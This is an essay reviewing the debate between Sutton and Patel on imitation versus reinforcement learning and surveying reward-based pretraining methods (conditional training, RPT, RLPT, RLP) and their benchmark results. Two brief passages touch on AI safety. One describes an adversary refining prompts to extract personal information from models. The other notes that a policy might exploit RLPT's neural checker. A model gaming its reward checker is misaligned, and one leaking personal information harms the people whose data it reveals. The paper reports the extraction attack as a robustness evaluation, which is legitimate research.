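The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton, who helped invent the policy gradient, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen when it acts. He also denies that pretraining supplies a prior, meaning an initial belief that experience can correct. His reason is that experience can only correct a belief if something counts as correct, and next-token prediction doesn't define the right thing to say. In RL, the right action is the one that earns reward.

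Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, because a predictor doesn't influence the tokens that arrive. He added that a language model in use doesn't learn from surprises, such as an unexpected response from a user.

Sutton made an exception for mathematics, where he accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He sees mathematics as closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, where an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions. His objection therefore applies least to the kind of task on which RL has improved language models most.

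He also argues from history, observing in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that rely on computation and experience. He concedes that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and switch later, but says that in practice they get locked into the first approach and others overtake them. He calls his explanation for this speculative.

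### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that imitation and RL lie on a continuum. He describes next-token prediction as RL with one-token episodes, in which the model is rewarded according to how well it predicted the true token. He accepts that the true token shows only what a person wrote, but he thinks imitating people obviously helps a model learn from ground truth later, which is the part that matters to him. Models trained with RL have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he argues that no one could have trained them to do so from randomly initialized weights.

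Patel also cites the game of Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned from reward. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger, but AlphaGo was already better than any human, so its human data had not limited it much. He compares pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to reach what replaces them. He agrees with Sutton that language models learn inefficiently, depend on a limited supply of human text and don't learn on the job, and he expects their successors to follow Sutton's ideas.

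The evidence favors Patel's view that the prior helps. Ranzato and colleagues' text generators never learned from reward when training started from random weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares many combinations of pretraining and RL. It finds that, for a fixed amount of RL compute, a lower pretraining loss predicts a higher reward, and that models pretrained on more text improve faster during RL.

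The formula for the optimal policy is also an answer to Sutton's point about ground truth. In it, the reward defines what is right, and the base model is a prior, even though its training included no such definition.

None of this refutes the historical argument, which concerns the method that works best in the end. The 2026 paper extrapolates from its results that the best share of compute for RL rises as total compute grows, as both men would expect.

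### Cross-entropy as a reward

Patel's comparison between prediction and RL has an exact form, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, derive. Let p(a) be the probability that the network gives to token a in some context, and let x be the token that comes next in the training text. The gradient for ordinary prediction is

∇ ln p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x) = E[ r(a) × ∇ ln p(a) ], with a sampled from the network

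r(a) = 1/p(a) if a = x, and 0 otherwise

The right-hand side is the policy gradient for an episode of one token, with r treated as a constant during differentiation. Training on the cross-entropy loss is therefore equivalent to training on a reward, but this reward differs from Patel's because it is larger when the model gave the true token a lower probability. The reward for choosing the true token is 2 if its probability was 0.5, and 100 if its probability was 0.01.

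Dividing the reward by p, the probability the model gives the token, keeps the model from collapsing onto the most common answer. Suppose 30% of the web pages that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 70% say Sydney. With a flat reward of 1 for matching the page, the best policy always answers Sydney, but with a reward of 1/p, it reproduces the 30% and 70%. Prediction also avoids the search that RL requires. RL would need about 100 samples to produce a token with a probability of 0.01 once, whereas the training text supplies it immediately.

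So Patel is right that the two kinds of training are mathematically continuous. But Sutton's distinction still holds, because this reward depends only on what the author wrote next, and the network's choice doesn't change the text that follows.

Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, then changed the reward for the true token to

r = (1/p)^((1 − p)^α)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. When the true token has a probability of 0.2, the reward is 5 at α = 0, about 5.5 at α = −0.25 and about 4.2 at α = 0.5. A negative α concentrates probability on the true token, and a positive α leaves it more spread out. Another variant gives a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the network's 100 most probable.

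They trained networks of five sizes, from 1 to 20 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, starting from random parameters. Each variant used the same amount of text as the cross-entropy baseline. They then trained three of the sizes on 100 billion more tokens with a larger share of reasoning data, and afterward applied GRPO on mathematics.

At 1 billion parameters, the change made no useful difference. The average over 19 tests was 31.41 with α = −0.25, 31.55 with cross-entropy and 31.08 with α = 0.5. In the larger networks, α = −0.25 beat cross-entropy after the extra 100 billion tokens. During RL, it also beat α = 0.5 on average accuracy, majority vote and pass@64 in the two sizes where Wu and colleagues report a clear trend. Although α = 0.5 gave a more varied starting policy, variety collapsed early in RL and the answers became much shorter. Penalizing improbable tokens also helped.

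This experiment changes the reward from the first token of pretraining, but the reward still measures only agreement with existing text. The result is therefore about which form of prediction loss works best, and the experiment does not test whether a model can learn from the consequences of what it writes.

### The argument that prediction is a trap

In *Position*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Han, Pari and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires pretraining on reward. A network can lower its prediction loss by using superficial patterns. For example, it can learn from "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. Most web text makes this worse because it records results without the reasoning behind them. RL then starts from a model that relies on these patterns, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to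 that model. Han and colleagues describe the result as a local minimum, a state that small changes cannot improve although a better solution exists.

They would first reward the network for solving artificial tasks that use few tokens, then transfer its reasoning to language, and store facts in a separate memory. They consider training on language with reward alone infeasible because a random policy would almost never find a good answer when choosing among some 40,000 possible tokens at each step. They acknowledge that generating data through interaction is resource-intensive and that skills from artificial tasks may not transfer.

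As evidence that current models reason shallowly, they gave six models simple tasks in two deliberately obscure programming languages. The prompts explained the rules and included worked examples, but average accuracy was only 12% in one language and 29% in the other. The best model in the harder language, OpenAI's o1, sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. The models date from 2024, and their successors are much stronger programmers. The result also fits the argument poorly, since o1, which had received extensive RL after pretraining, did far better than the rest.

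They tested the order of training directly with Go on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned only from reward, while others first imitated games by 100 top players and then learned from reward with a KL penalty. The reward-only agent won 66% of its games against an imitator with a penalty of 0.1 and 92% against one with a penalty of 0.5.

Both opponents had the same pretraining, so the difference between 66% and 92% comes from the penalty. Han and colleagues concede that both routes could reach the same policy without a penalty and with unlimited training, but they argue that language models need the penalty to avoid gibberish. That is true for learned reward models, but many methods for training reasoning models omit the penalty. Go is also unusually well suited to a random start, because every game has a winner and so even two random players produce something to reward.

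In their test on language, Han and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick out perpendicular vectors from a list:

| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Example answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |

Training on bare answers made the model skip its reasoning, and RL did not restore that reasoning. But all three versions started from the same pretrained model, as Han and colleagues acknowledge when they call the test a proxy. The version that was most accurate on new problems had gone through ordinary pretraining and then RL, the order they criticize.

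In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, RL quickly removed a shallow habit of guessing, but only from networks that had learned from worked examples. This suggests a narrower version of the claim, that the trap may come more from training on text without reasoning than from prediction itself.

### Evidence that would decide the question

A direct test would be to train two networks of the same size with the same total compute, then give both unfamiliar problems. One would learn from reward from the start, on tasks like those Han and colleagues propose. The other would learn to predict text and then receive RL without a KL penalty. If the reward-first network did better and its lead grew with compute, the result would strongly support Han and colleagues. If the other network caught up with more RL, starting with prediction would at worst slow learning.

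Testing Sutton's position requires a longer experiment, in which agents keep learning while they act in a changing environment. Patel would be wrong if agents that started as language models plateaued at a lower level than agents that started from scratch. A faster start for the language models would not refute Sutton, because he expects them to do well at first.

### Labeling the pretraining text

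Quark added reward tokens to a GPT-2 that was already pretrained, whereas Korbak, Shi and colleagues put them into the pretraining text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with the smallest GPT-2's architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for that size.

Software assigned all the rewards, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. It divided each document into sentences or lines of code and gave each of these segments a reward R. In separate experiments, R was the negative of one of three measures: the probability that the sentence was toxic, the number of pieces of personal information per character, or the number of violations of Python's style guide per character.

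The researchers compared ordinary prediction with five ways to use the reward. In this table, sᵢ is a segment, and each probability depends on the preceding text.

| Method | Quantity that training maximizes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | Σ ln p(sᵢ) |
| Filtering | Σ ln p(sᵢ), only for documents with a high average R |
| Conditional training | Σ ln p(cᵢ, sᵢ), where cᵢ is a "good" or "bad" token before the segment |
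| Unlikelihood | Σ ln p(sᵢ) for good segments, plus a multiple of Σ ln(1 − p) over the tokens of bad ones |
| Reward-weighted regression | Σ ln p(sᵢ) × exp(R(sᵢ)/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, with R minus a learned estimate of R |

Conditional training gave the best compromise between reducing unwanted text and preserving ability. When the program started each text with the "good" token, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The network's general language ability was about the same, although it did worse at writing working code. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but it reduced ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

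The two regressions did poorly. This is surprising, because a model that fit the reward-weighted objective perfectly would match the formula for the optimal penalized policy, with the training data in place of the base model.

To test whether timing matters, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary networks after 50% or 90% of their training and used the reward only for the remaining tokens, so all the networks saw the same amount of text. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when the reward was added halfway, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last 300 million tokens. (The paper prints 3.3 billion instead of 300 million, which contradicts its own setup.) The early labels also made the network harder to attack. An adversary that kept improving its prompts needed ten rounds to extract as much personal information as it got from a fine-tuned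 network in one.

However, the network that received labels from the start also received more of them. Labeling only the first half of the text would have shown whether 1.66 billion labeled tokens work better early or late. Korbak and colleagues also tried RL with a KL penalty as the later stage, but left it out because it did worse than their supervised methods. Their result supports early labels over late labels in a small network, but provides little evidence about a well-run RLHF stage on a large one.

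Developers have to score the whole training set to add labels, but they can reuse the scores for later models. As in Quark's tests, the same software computed both the reward and the final score.

### Rewarding a correct next token

Conditional training rewards text that other people wrote. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, instead reward a model's own reasoning about what comes next. In their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the model reads the beginning of a text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the continuation:

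r = 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends

r = 0 otherwise

If the text continues "size and decreases", predicting either "size" or "size and" earns a reward of 1, while predicting "siz" earns 0. The model makes eight predictions at each position, and GRPO strengthens the reasoning that led to the correct predictions. The method turns any text into problems with checkable answers, so it needs no human labels.

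Despite its name, reinforcement pre-training (RPT) was tested on a model that had already been pretrained, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had also learned to reason from R1's answers. Dong and colleagues trained it on the text of 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the easiest of three sets of such tokens, accuracy rose from 41.6% with ordinary prediction to 45.1% with RPT. On the hardest set, it rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. This matched a model with 32 billion parameters, but RPT takes far more computation per prediction because it writes a chain of reasoning for every token.

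RPT also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 other problems, the RPT model scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the model it started from. A model trained further with ordinary prediction on the same text scored 10.7%. That is a weak baseline, since training a reasoning model on plain solutions probably made it stop reasoning at length. Dong and colleagues don't report matching the compute, and they don't include a model that learned from the final answers to the same problems.

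Reasonable alternatives also count as errors under this reward. After "we can go over some", both "examples" and "steps" would fit, but only the word in the original text earns the reward. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticizes such methods for this reason and applies RL to tasks with definite answers instead. Because the reward is flat, it also favors the single most likely continuation.

*LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to looped language models, which process their internal state several times before producing each token instead of writing out their reasoning.

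### Rewarding a correct next sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, relax the requirement for an exact match. In their method, RLPT, the model reasons about the next sentence and then writes it. A second language model compares the prediction with the real text:

r = 1 if the prediction means the same as the opening part of the real continuation

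r = 0 otherwise

The method trains the model on two tasks. In the first, the model sees only the preceding text. In the second, it fills a gap with text on both sides, and a constant between 0 and 1 sets the weight of this task. An earlier version required the prediction to match the meaning of exactly one sentence, which failed because some sentences contain a single formula and others a whole solution. Unlike RPT, this method uses a neural network to check predictions, and a policy might learn to exploit that network.

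Li and colleagues started with pretrained Llama and Qwen models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, because an untrained network could not attempt the task. The training text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, with question-and-answer data added for mathematics. In the 4-billion-parameter model, RLPT raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from 31.3% to 39.4%, and on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%.

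The baseline was the instruction-tuned model with no further training, so the gains include the effect of extra compute and data. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the expected answer format. The small Llama model went from 16.7% to 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

### Rewarding useful reasoning

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use probabilities, which allow a finer reward. The model reads part of a text and writes a thought c. The program then measures how much the thought helped to predict the true next token x:

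r(c) = ln p(x | context, c) − ln p̄(x | context)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts the next token without a thought. If the true token has a probability of 0.2 without the thought and 0.5 with it, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the thought lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. RLP's average reward over the training text equals the reduction in cross-entropy, in nats, that the thoughts produce. Training compares 16 thoughts at each position and changes only the probabilities of the tokens in those thoughts.

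At the standard settings, learning from one token of text can require 16 thoughts of 2,048 tokens each, or 32,768 generated tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, therefore used one randomly chosen token per document. They compared RLP with ordinary prediction on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. After RLP on documents totaling 170 million tokens, the model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science. It averaged 35.0% after ordinary prediction on the same documents, and 38.0% after ordinary prediction on 6 billion tokens, which took as much compute as RLP. This is the best-controlled comparison among the methods that reward reasoning, and it indicates that the gain doesn't come from compute alone.

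RLP also beat RPT at equal compute, 42.9% to 35.7%, though both results come from the RLP paper. The gains appeared with academic papers, textbooks, web data and reasoning exercises. But the web data consisted of questions and answers, which are closer to the tests than typical web pages are.

### Gains after further training

Developers would normally apply SFT or RL after any of these methods, so an early lead matters only if it lasts through that training. The table below shows each method's lead over its baseline in percentage points. The later training was RL on checkable problems, preceded by SFT in the RLP experiments.

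| Method and model | Baseline | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion | Starting model | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLPT, 4 billion, AIME 2024 | Instruction-tuned model | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| RLP, 1.7 billion | Ordinary prediction, same tokens | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12 billion | Ordinary prediction, more tokens | 18.5 | 2.8 |

RPT kept its lead, but that test had only 200 questions, and the later RL used only 256. In the other three comparisons, about half of the lead or more disappeared. The change was largest for the 12-billion-parameter model, where ordinary post-training raised the baseline from 42.8% to 65.3% without any RLP. Later training could evidently provide most of what RLP had added there. On science questions with several sampled answers, the baseline finished ahead, at 66.9% to 64.8%. The remaining leads may still be worth having, but the equal-compute comparison for RLP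 did not include the later training.

The starting points also limit what we can conclude from these results about Sutton's objection. Nvidia added the RLP reward to its 12-billion-parameter model only after 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, which is 99% of the 20 trillion its baseline received.
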